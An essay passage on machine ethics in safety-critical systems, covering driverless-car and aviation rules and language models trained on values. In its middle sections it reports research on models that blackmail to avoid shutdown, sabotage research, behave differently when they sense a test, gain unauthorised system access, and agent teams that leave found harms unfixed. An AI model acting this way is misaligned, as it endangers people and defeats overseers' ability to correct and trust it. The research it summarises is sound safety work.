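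The regulation's own braking figures show how a rule can respect vulnerability without considering anyone's age. A vehicle must avoid hitting a road user who enters its lane, and who was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, if the time to collision is more than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β is the braking the vehicle can use, ρ is the 0.1 seconds it takes to start braking, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full strength. For an ordinary car, β is 6 m/s² and τ is 0.3 seconds. At 60 km/h, this gives 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres.

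For a bus with standing passengers, β depends on what the bus might hit. It is 6 m/s² for a pedestrian or cyclist but only 2.4 m/s² for a vehicle that cuts in, which raises the threshold at 60 km/h to 3.63 seconds. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. To prevent such falls, the regulators have in effect accepted more collisions with other vehicles, but not with unprotected pedestrians or cyclists. They made this transfer of risk openly, by specifying numerical values for β.

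### The German commission and statute

The ban on weighting by personal characteristics goes back to an ethics commission that Germany's transport ministry set up in 2016. The commission, chaired by former Federal Constitutional Court judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules for automated and connected driving in June 2017.

Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission held that the right decision depends on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved, so nobody can clearly standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It compared the car with a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others. Under German law, the driver would act unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. A court makes that judgement afterwards, based on the circumstances,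 and a programmer cannot readily turn it into a general rule in advance.

Rule 9 prohibits some choices in an unavoidable accident but does not specify the right one. A system may not distinguish people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or offset victims against each other. Those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. However, the rule allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

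It is not obvious how a system could reduce the number of victims without offsetting them against one another. The commission reasoned that such programming can be in everyone's interest if people adopt it before anyone knows who the victims will be. Suppose six people might end up in a dilemma, five in one group and one alone, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. If the car always spares the larger group, each person's chance of dying is one in six. If it always spares the smaller group, the chance is five in six, so everyone would choose to have it spare the larger group.

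The argument supports sparing the larger group only if the same people do not keep ending up in the smaller one. That condition may fail on real roads. Pedestrians often walk alone, while a car may carry four people, so the rule could regularly favour passengers.

Germany put part of this into law in 2021. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, an autonomous vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of what is at stake, putting human life first. If human lives are at risk either way, it may not weight them by personal characteristics. Section 1f sets out the duties of owners, technical supervisors and manufacturers, so the statute separates the machine's behaviour from people's conduct more clearly than the European regulation does.

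The European ban of 2022 is close to a translation of the German one, so its drafters probably took it from there. The European rule against ranking people outside the vehicle below its passengers is not in the German section 1e. It is closest to the commission's sentence about people who are not involved, but it protects more people because it also covers drivers of other cars, who help create the risk. Neither the European nor the German text includes an equivalent of the commission's statement about reducing the number of injuries.

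### The UN rules of 2026

The rules the UN forum adopted in June 2026 come in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both rely mainly on the maker's conduct. Besides the safety case and the monitoring on real roads, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, an organised set of processes for managing safety from design to retirement. A co-chairman of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting record in *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft has no single performance figure to meet.

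Some requirements concern the machine. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, the system must avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects, obey traffic laws and hand control safely to a human. Overall, it must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

Neither that overview nor the outline in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) mentions any rule about choosing between lives. The overview may have left one out, but lawyers advising carmakers would probably have mentioned a ban like Europe's.

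The comparison with a careful driver works well for following distances or approach speeds, where careful drivers behave in broadly similar ways and engineers can measure what they do. But it does not settle what a car should do in a dilemma, because there is no agreed answer to what a competent and careful driver would do, as the German commission pointed out in rule 8. A maker could therefore meet the UN standard with a car that slightly favours its passengers, as long as the car is safe enough overall.

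The careful-driver standard needs interpretation even in ordinary traffic. Britain proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that level of safety, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One manufacturer might compare its car's crashes with those of a mathematical model of a reference driver, while another might list the behaviours expected of a good driver, and they could reach different conclusions about the same car.

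Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but under the formal notice (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July 2026, countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement that governs the regulation object, it will become law at the end of January 2027 for those that have not objected. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States and China, and does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA, each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of it into national law, or to give notice of why it cannot.

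Inside Global Tech expects the European Union to bring UN Regulation No. 185 into its approval system. The Commission would then have to decide what happens to Annex II. If the UN regulation replaced it, EU approval law could lose the clauses on personal characteristics and on people outside the vehicle, although Germany's statute would remain.

### Ethics-based assessment in aviation

Aviation regulators use the word "ethics" more freely, but mostly in a different sense. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In it, EASA asks applicants for an "ethics-based assessment" alongside the safety and security assessments. The questions in the ethics-based assessment come largely from a checklist for trustworthy AI by an expert group of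 the European Commission.

An applicant should check that the system protects personal data and does not manipulate its users or encourage them to become attached to it. Users should know that they are dealing with AI. The applicant should also consider the system's environmental impact and whether people will lose skills by relying on it. For example, a pilot who rarely lands without automation may land badly when it fails.

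The item on unfair bias applies where the bias could affect performance or safety. Suppose a speech recogniser for air traffic control makes more mistakes with some pilots' accents than with others. This would be unfair to those pilots and could also lead to a collision.

These questions concern what the developers considered and did. None requires an aircraft to rank its emergency landings by whom they might hurt, as ETHAN did in simulation, so EASA's ethics-based assessment is almost entirely engineering ethics. That is reasonable while a human oversees the decisions. An aircraft that had to choose its own crash site would need further requirements. In November 2025, EASA began turning its guidance into formal specifications with a proposal intended to align aviation with the European Union's AI Act.

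### IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7001

IEEE 7000 (2021) is a voluntary standard that describes a process for makers. A team studies how people will use a system and whom it will affect, asks those people what they value, ranks the values and turns them into requirements that engineers can implement and test. The team also records how it did this. For the driverless taxis that pass many crossings with a limited view, a team might turn residents' wish to cross safely into a maximum approach speed.

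The standard does not determine what that speed should be. Two companies could both follow it, with one choosing 20 km/h and the other 40 km/h. An assessor can check whether the team consulted the people who use the crossings and whether a requirement exists for each ethical value it chose, but conforming to IEEE 7000 does not show that a car behaves well.

IEEE 7001 (2021) covers the transparency of the system itself. Alan Winfield, the roboticist behind the e-puck trials, led the group that wrote it. The standard defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders, certifiers and accident investigators. At level 3 for users, a system can explain why it just did something, and at level 4 it can also explain what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A buyer or regulator can choose a level for each group, and an assessor can test whether the system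 reaches it.

Transparency is a property of the machine, but not a moral rule for choosing actions. A car that always protected its passengers first, and explained this clearly when asked, could score well on the transparency standard. The standard can still help enforce moral rules, because an authority could ask a level 4 system what it would do in imagined emergencies and compare its answers with what it does in simulation.

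### What an authority can check

Numerical requirements are the easiest to check. Under Annex III, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. An authority can test both requirements on a track with a dummy. The results are good evidence of how the vehicle handles those situations, but not of how it handles a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

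The bans on ranking people are harder to check. An authority can begin with the documents, because Annex III requires the maker to list every input to the system and explain how each affects its behaviour. If estimated age is on the list, the authority should ask why. Its absence does not prove that age has no effect, because a neural network may respond to someone's posture or walking pace even if nobody has labelled these as signs of age.

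The authority could simulate the same emergency twice, once with a young adult and once with an old one, keeping their size, speed and path the same. If the car acts differently, it may be weighting people by age, or its detector may have recognised one of them later than the other. To tell these apart, the authority can repeat the runs and give the planning software the person's position directly. If the difference disappears, the fault is in detection and belongs to engineering ethics.

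The authority could test whether a car ranks its passenger first by giving it a choice between staying in lane, which endangers a pedestrian, and swerving, which gives its passenger a 1% chance of death. The authority would then raise the pedestrian's chance of death until the car swerves. A car that swerves once the pedestrian's risk passes 1% gives the two equal weight, while one that waits until 2% gives its passenger twice the weight. Authorities can already run this test because Annex III lets them test any requirement in Annex II, but neither of the Commission's guides describes such a test.

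After an accident, investigators could learn little from the records that the regulation requires. When the system starts emergency braking or detects a collision, for example, it must record what happened, the reason where appropriate, the date, time and position, and the software version. It does not have to record the other actions it considered or the risks it calculated for them. Investigators could learn when the car began to brake, but not whether it had rejected a path that was safer for the pedestrian in order to protect its passenger.

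The authority judges whether the maker has met its duties mainly from documents, audits and reports. It checks a sample of the safety argument and audits the safety management system, whose certificate lasts at most three years. The maker must report serious accidents without delay, report within a month any other problem that needs a remedy, and report overall performance every year. Documents alone can mislead, however. A description of the camera Uber used to monitor its safety drivers would have reassured a reviewer, but a log of who had watched the footage, and when, would have revealed the problem with this monitoring.

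In September 2026 Britain reported that some requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The next month Japan raised a problem with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Such a system may have no separate planning software for an authority to test, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The authority would have to rely more on running the whole system through paired scenes.

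The Netherlands has instead proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system covering their data, model development, testing and updates. Authorities would then not need special tests for each product or a new approval for each updated model. Auditing a company is more practical than testing every version of its software. But an update can unintentionally change how a network responds to an elderly pedestrian, and an auditor who looks only at the company's processes would find out only if those processes included a test for it.

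## Systems trained in values, and systems that do engineering work

A language model trained in values poses the same difficulty for an authority as an end-to-end driving model, because it has no separate moral rule to read. An inspector could read the ranking of principles in ETHAN, the emergency software for aircraft, and a programmer could edit it. Claude, Anthropic's language model, contains no such ranking. Any values it acquired in training are spread across its numerical weights, where nobody can look them up.

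### From a written statement to trained behaviour

Anthropic has a written statement, called a *constitution*, of how Claude should act and why. It was much shorter at first. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, Anthropic aimed in 2021 for an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and the constitution followed in December 2022 as a plain-text list.

Anthropic's constitution affects Claude through training examples. In one procedure, a model invents a scene in which someone asks for help with a difficult problem, drafts a reply, and then rewrites it to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Training adjusts the weights to make such replies more likely. Deleting a sentence from the constitution would not change the existing model. Retraining might change the corresponding behaviour, but nobody could be sure that it had changed only that.

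This combines top-down and bottom-up methods, because people write the principles and the software learns from examples what they mean in practice. Vishwanath and Slavkovik add that alignment researchers often look for values people already agree on instead of starting from a moral theory. A company that writes its own constitution can take either of these approaches or neither.

A trained value can also depend on details, such as the system's name, that would not affect a programmed rule like the one ETHAN uses to rank landing sites. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved more often in a test that gave it the chance to sabotage cancer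 research when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

### What carried over in Anthropic's experiments

In 2025 Anthropic reported that language models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handled a company's email, which revealed that an employee called Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out. It measured Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

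| Additional training | Amount (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the AI's ethical reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

(A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

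The plain examples helped surprisingly little, although each showed an AI refusing to do almost exactly what the tests tempted it to do. Adding the reasons helped much more. The advice examples resembled the tests less, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much of the other material. Their quality mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues did not rewrite each reply to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

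They then ran a broader automated assessment of situations unlike the three tests. Training on imitations of the tests brought no comparable improvement there, while the model trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misbehaviour. The production model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on imitations of the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Direct training had made the tests mostly useless for judging behaviour in other situations. A carmaker would have the same problem if it trained its detector on pictures of the dummies at the approval track.

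Documents about the constitution also helped, especially when combined with fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Together they cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments, although few of the stories involved blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefit of the constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning. However, the models did not absorb everything, as they answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did so.

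All three tests score the model's actions, not its reasons. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the model writes for its user, so their result is that examples with good explanations lead to better actions. This doesn't show that the model acts because of the explanation. One model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and then recommended it. After training on advice, a model wrote out five options and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. That response is much better, but the model's choice could still have had causes other than the explanation it gave.

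To test a system's reasons, an evaluator would change one morally relevant fact at a time and check whether the system's action changed too. Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe a related complaint about Delphi, a system that predicts Americans' moral judgements. Delphi's makers said it drew on John Rawls's theory of justice, but critics replied that the makers had left out what the theory means by justice. Software can match people's judgements on familiar cases without basing its answers on whatever makes those judgements right.

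### How far trained values generalise

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a gloomier view from another Anthropic team, which studies what happens inside models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In the meantime, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor operational security and partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

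The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over to some new situations, and they warn that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere. Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But each failure already had a public benchmark, so the agents knew what they were trying to fix. The evidence is weakest for failures that nobody has described yet, which are the ones that worry safety engineers most.

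Two models can go through the same final training and come out with different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by first training each model on documents about a different statement of intended conduct. An assessor who examined only the final training data could not have told the models apart, so a maker needs to keep a record of every training stage.

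### A safety case that relies on trained values

Suppose a taxi company uses a language model to replace the remote assistant in Novi who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. The company trains the model to put children's safety before punctuality, and it gives no unsafe answers in 1,000 simulated encounters with buses. By the 3/n rule used earlier for road deaths, we can be 95% confident that its rate of unsafe answers is below 0.3%. At 100 such questions a day, it could still give an unsafe answer about every three days. The 0.3% limit also holds only if real encounters resemble the simulated ones, and only for the version the company tested.

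Language models are also difficult to test because they may behave differently when their input looks like a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such awareness found before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The method uses two copies of a model. One describes the numbers inside the model in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although nothing it wrote mentioned this. If the taxi company's model did the same, its 1,000 good answers would be evidence only of how it behaves when it treats a situation as a test.

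Reading a model's internals could fill part of this gap. The method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so they checked their findings by other means. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The older method of reading the model's written reasoning is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

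Trained values can therefore support a safety case, but they should not be its only support. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal to surround components that can be assured only weakly with something engineers can assure strongly. The taxi company could add ordinary code that limits a car to 10 km/h whenever it passes a large stationary vehicle, whatever the language model answers. At that speed, braking at 7 m/s² stops the car in about half a metre. A wrong answer would still be a failure, but a child stepping out from behind the bus would probably survive. The safety case would then rest mainly on a speed limit and brakes, which an authority knows how to test.

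### When agents do the engineering

The agents that Chen and colleagues used did safety engineering themselves. They searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A carmaker could similarly have agents write braking software, test it and draft the safety case. An agent has not signed a code of conduct, so it does not break one by leaving the detector's poor result at dusk out of its report, but the public depends on that report as much as on a human engineer's.

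Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied how agents handle this kind of work alone and in teams. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them and treating nobody else would cost

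(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. No program could meet both targets, and the agents had to choose how many missed patients to accept for the sake of the budget.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and each coder wrote one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28 than programs by a single agent, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

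Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those that did were less likely to try to fix it, and more likely to leave the problem to another agent or explain it away. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other people's work without permission can also cause harm. But when every agent kept to its own part, none took responsibility for the patients' safety.

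Several obvious remedies did not work reliably: having agents review one another's code, telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility, and telling coders to report concerns to the manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

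The table shows how much each arrangement improved on an ordinary team in the sepsis task, in percentage points of cases caught. The last column gives the improvement that remained after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and attempted a repair.

| Arrangement | Improvement | Remaining improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
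| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that it came from more testing and repair. The specification's benefit hardly changes, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification instead made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

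This explanation is plausible, but another language model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, and it had access to each program's results. The same three behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task, and all the agents were Claude models. Still, the practical advice resembles what accident investigators have told human organisations for decades, and it takes little effort to follow.

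The failure in the sepsis teams concerns both machine ethics and engineering ethics. An agent that noticed the missed patients and moved on would have acted differently with better priorities. But the agent was also doing an engineer's job, and people had divided the work so that no agent was responsible for the result. A company that uses such teams has to judge its agents' conduct to judge whether its own engineering was careful.

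### Who answers for the design

Naming an AI agent as safety lead improves the work, but the agent cannot be held accountable for it, because it cannot lose a professional registration or compensate an injured cyclist. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* argues that AI is no substitute for engineering judgement, and that accountability is non-negotiable because engineers produce things that act on the physical world. The engineers' codes support the same conclusion because they place their duties on real people, so a named engineer has to sign for the design.

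The harder question is what that engineer can check. If agents write 2,000 test reports for our car overnight, and the engineer has a 40-hour week to review them, each report gets 72 seconds. The engineer could instead examine 60 reports chosen at random. If all 60 are accurate, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the reports are misleading, but that could still be nearly 100 reports, and the one about dusk could easily be among them.

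A signature does not make up for this because, as Tan puts it, human acceptance gives a piece of work authority but does not make it correct. Tan cites research showing that both experts and beginners rely too much on automation, that training alone does not prevent this, and that people accept an AI's recommendations more readily when it explains them, even if they are wrong. A second AI is a less independent check than it seems. A study of more than 350 language models found that they tend to make the same mistakes.

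Tan proposes deciding separately for each piece of work whether AI should take part and what would justify accepting the result. An automatic check suits some pieces, a human decision suits others, and for some the engineers should keep their existing software or leave AI out. Tan tried this on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing spar, dividing the analysis into 17 units of work. An AI wrote the program that generated the part's geometry, and the geometry entered the analysis only after passing 23 automatic checks. Established software calculated the stresses. They looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same if the software divided the part into smaller pieces for the calculation, so the workflow withheld a pass and referred the matter to an engineer.

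This uses an engineer's limited time well, because the engineer received one unresolved question and the reason it was unresolved. The method works only if someone has chosen the right checks. A program can confirm that a bracket has four holes of the correct size even if nobody has asked whether a mechanic can reach the bolts. Tan recognises this problem and does not claim that the method shows a structure to be safe.

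*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. The design used 8.1% less steel than one that more than 200 people had developed over two years. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, gave the design Approval in Principle after three rounds of questions. Because the system had logged every step, its makers could trace each questioned result to the calculation behind it. The log also gives the person who signs off on the design a definite record to inspect, which is an advantage over relying on a human designer's memory.

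Yu and colleagues also treat the approval as proof that their automated reviewer's threshold predicts professional judgement. The reviewer scores designs out of 100 and accepts those that reach 85, provided that no part of the score falls below 60. They submitted only their best design, which scored 91. One success cannot prove that the threshold works, because even if only one in twenty accepted designs could win approval, a single submission would have a 5% chance of success. Nobody submitted a design that scored 85, or one that the reviewer had rejected. The design was also refined during the society's review, so the approved version was not quite the one the automated reviewer had scored. Yu and colleagues plan to rely on the reviewer for thousands of further designs, which seems premature. They do accept that this early approval does not replace detailed design, inspection during construction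 or final type approval.

An engineer who signs for such a design can check that the requirements are right, that the tests are relevant to them, and that someone has followed up every unresolved result, and can independently repeat a few calculations. Anything the engineer is not competent to judge needs a signature from someone qualified, or it should stay out of the design. This depends on having enough people with the experience to notice what is missing. Americo Scotti, a contributor to *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, asks who will provide the knowledge that AI systems draw on in the medium and long term. The same concern applies to the people who check these systems, since an engineer who has never had a stress calculation go wrong may not think to ask whether using smaller pieces would have changed the answer.

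## Whether safety-critical machines need ethics of their own

Machine ethics may seem unnecessary if engineers must answer for every design an AI system produces, and companies for everything their cars do. Several philosophers and engineers have argued that safety-critical systems can do without it. Their opponents seldom claim that machines have consciences. A machine has "ethics of its own", in the modest sense used here, if its software takes moral considerations into account when choosing an action, as the e-puck robots' software did and SMIRK's did not.

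### People choose everything a machine does

The simplest argument for engineering ethics alone has three premises.

1. People decide everything a machine does, by programming it, training it or putting it to work.
2. Whoever decides what a machine does is responsible for the results.
3. If people are responsible for a machine's decisions, the ethics of those decisions is just the ethics of those people.

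If all three are true, machine ethics has no subject of its own. Johnson and Miller's *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008) belongs to this tradition. Johnson and Miller want designers to keep responsibility "tethered to humans", according to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). Asaro similarly holds that a driverless car's designers take over the driver's responsibility.

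The first premise is plausible for a hand-written braking rule but not for a learned component. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for a growing class of machine actions, "no one has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He called this a responsibility gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Matthias thinks the gap grows as machines become more complex and people less able to intervene directly.

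*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) explains the gap using two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle. A person is to blame only if they had enough control for the action to reflect what they intended, and if they either understood the action and its likely consequences or failed to understand them through negligence.

Suppose our car's detector misses a child in a dinosaur costume. Nobody at the company intended this or could have predicted it, so neither condition holds for this miss. But the engineers knew the network would miss up to 7% of pedestrians and chose to release it, so both conditions hold for that choice. There is therefore a gap in responsibility for missing this child, but little gap in responsibility for accepting a detector that was certain to miss somebody.

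Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argue in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* that designers keep strong moral responsibility even for an agent that can learn and rewrite the whole table governing its behaviour. That seems right as long as someone chose to release an agent with that ability. According to *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, Miller also led work on a set of rules under which everyone who designs, develops or deploys a computing system shares responsibility for it.

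Burton and colleagues describe two other gaps. The *semantic gap* is the difference between what people want from a system and what they manage to specify. For example, human drivers often cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, even where this is illegal. A car that always obeyed the line might surprise the driver behind and cause a rear-end collision. If nobody has specified what the car should do in such a case, people have not decided everything it does.

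The *liability gap* concerns compensation. In English law, an employer usually has to pay if an employee negligently injures someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose a warehouse replaces its forklift driver with an automated forklift, which runs over a visitor's foot. The forklift is not a legal person, so it cannot commit negligence for which the warehouse would have to pay. The visitor must either prove that the warehouse itself was careless, which is difficult if it followed the manufacturer's instructions, or sue the manufacturer. But the manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after the sale, as it might in a machine that keeps learning, so the visitor could end up with nothing. Legislators can close this gap by deciding who must pay, without deciding who is to blame.

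To close the gap in moral responsibility, Burton and colleagues suggest *reflective equilibrium*, a method they take mainly from John Rawls. A panel of people with technical knowledge and experience of city driving, but no financial stake, would consider borderline situations found in simulation, such as whether the car may exceed the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. The panel would compare its judgements with its moral principles and with what is technically feasible, then revise whichever seemed least secure until they were all consistent. The makers would then have more control over the car's behaviour and understand it better, so it would be fairer to hold them responsible.

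This is a sensible proposal, but the panel would be doing machine ethics, because people can't take full responsibility for a car's decisions without working out how it should make them.

The third premise has the same weakness, because knowing who is responsible for a decision does not show which decision is right. Suppose two carmakers both accept full responsibility for their cars, and one company's cars pass cyclists one metre away while the other's pass 1.5 metres away. The companies are equally accountable, but the cars that pass closer put cyclists in more danger.

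According to *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, Anthony Beavers draws a similar distinction. He counts anything that "does the right thing morally, however determined" as a moral agent, and treats responsible moral agents separately. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* describes a growing trend towards separating moral agency from responsibility, but disputes the usual view that robots cannot be responsible.

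A defender of the argument could reply that choosing the passing distance is simply part of an engineer's job. That is a reasonable description, but someone still has to choose the distance, and a hazard analysis cannot determine what it should be.

### Whether a machine could be moral at all

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) also concludes that responsibility stays with people, but he argues from the nature of ethics. He compares two men who use phone apps to make decisions. Brian uses an app to calculate the compound interest on a mortgage and acts on the answer. Adam has to decide whether doctors should make every effort to save his comatose father or let him die so that his organs can save three other people. He asks an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well that night. Brian has behaved sensibly, but Adam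 seems shallow, however good the advice was.

Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains the difference by arguing that a moral problem belongs to a particular person. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but only Adam can make Adam's decision, and any remorse will be his. How much weight we give to moral advice also depends partly on the life the adviser has led. A machine has had no such life and cannot feel remorse, so Sparrow thinks it can neither make a moral decision nor speak with moral authority. On this view, designers and users do all the ethics that AI involves.

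This argument is persuasive about Adam but less relevant to a car. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect, which is all that machine ethics in the modest sense requires. A driver who swerves by reflex may feel terrible remorse afterwards, but the capacity for remorse did not cause the swerve.

Sparrow adds that high moral stakes may be a strong reason not to use AI at all. That is good advice for decisions about life support, which a family can take days to make. But the alternative to AI driving is human drivers, who injure more people per mile than Waymo's cars do in the cities where Waymo operates, so there is also a moral reason to use AI.

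### Safe machines instead of moral ones

In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2013), Yampolskiy called machine ethics the wrong approach and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove themselves safe, even while repeatedly improving their own design. In *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argued that if people let machines make moral decisions about them, they may never get that power back, and they cannot punish a machine that decides badly. In his view, makers should therefore treat an AI system like any other product and check whether it strictly follows its specification. A military drone might locate possible targets, for example, but a human should decide whether to fire.

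He objects to a machine that debates right and wrong and passes judgement on people. Nobody has built such a machine, and his objections do not obviously apply to a car that follows a published rule about cyclists. It is harder to say whether engineers can specify what counts as "safe" without making moral choices.

The F-16 fighter has a system called Auto GCAS that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that it has saved 13 pilots since 2014. The system uses no machine learning and its purpose is simple, yet its designers had to rank its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts its main task last. It waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, so that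 it does not interrupt the mission unnecessarily.

That delay leaves less room for error, but acting earlier might not have made pilots safer. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake by such a system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers had to weigh the pilot's life, the pilot's freedom to fly the aircraft and the success of the mission. Another team could have ranked these priorities differently and still called the result safe.

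Yampolskiy could reply that the designers settled all this before anyone flew with the system, and that Auto GCAS itself follows their specification and does not reason about ethics. That is true, and probably the best version of his argument. But safety engineering then includes moral choices about how the machine should behave, so it has not replaced them. Proving that the machine follows its specification would also not show that the specified priorities were right, as with ETHAN's ranking of emergency landings.

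Yampolskiy concedes that safety engineering can work only for systems that are not fully autonomous. He thinks fully autonomous machines can never be safe and should never exist, but he does not expect to persuade the world. His interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, considers safety engineering and machine ethics complementary, and thinks safety engineering may be enough for the limited systems of the time.

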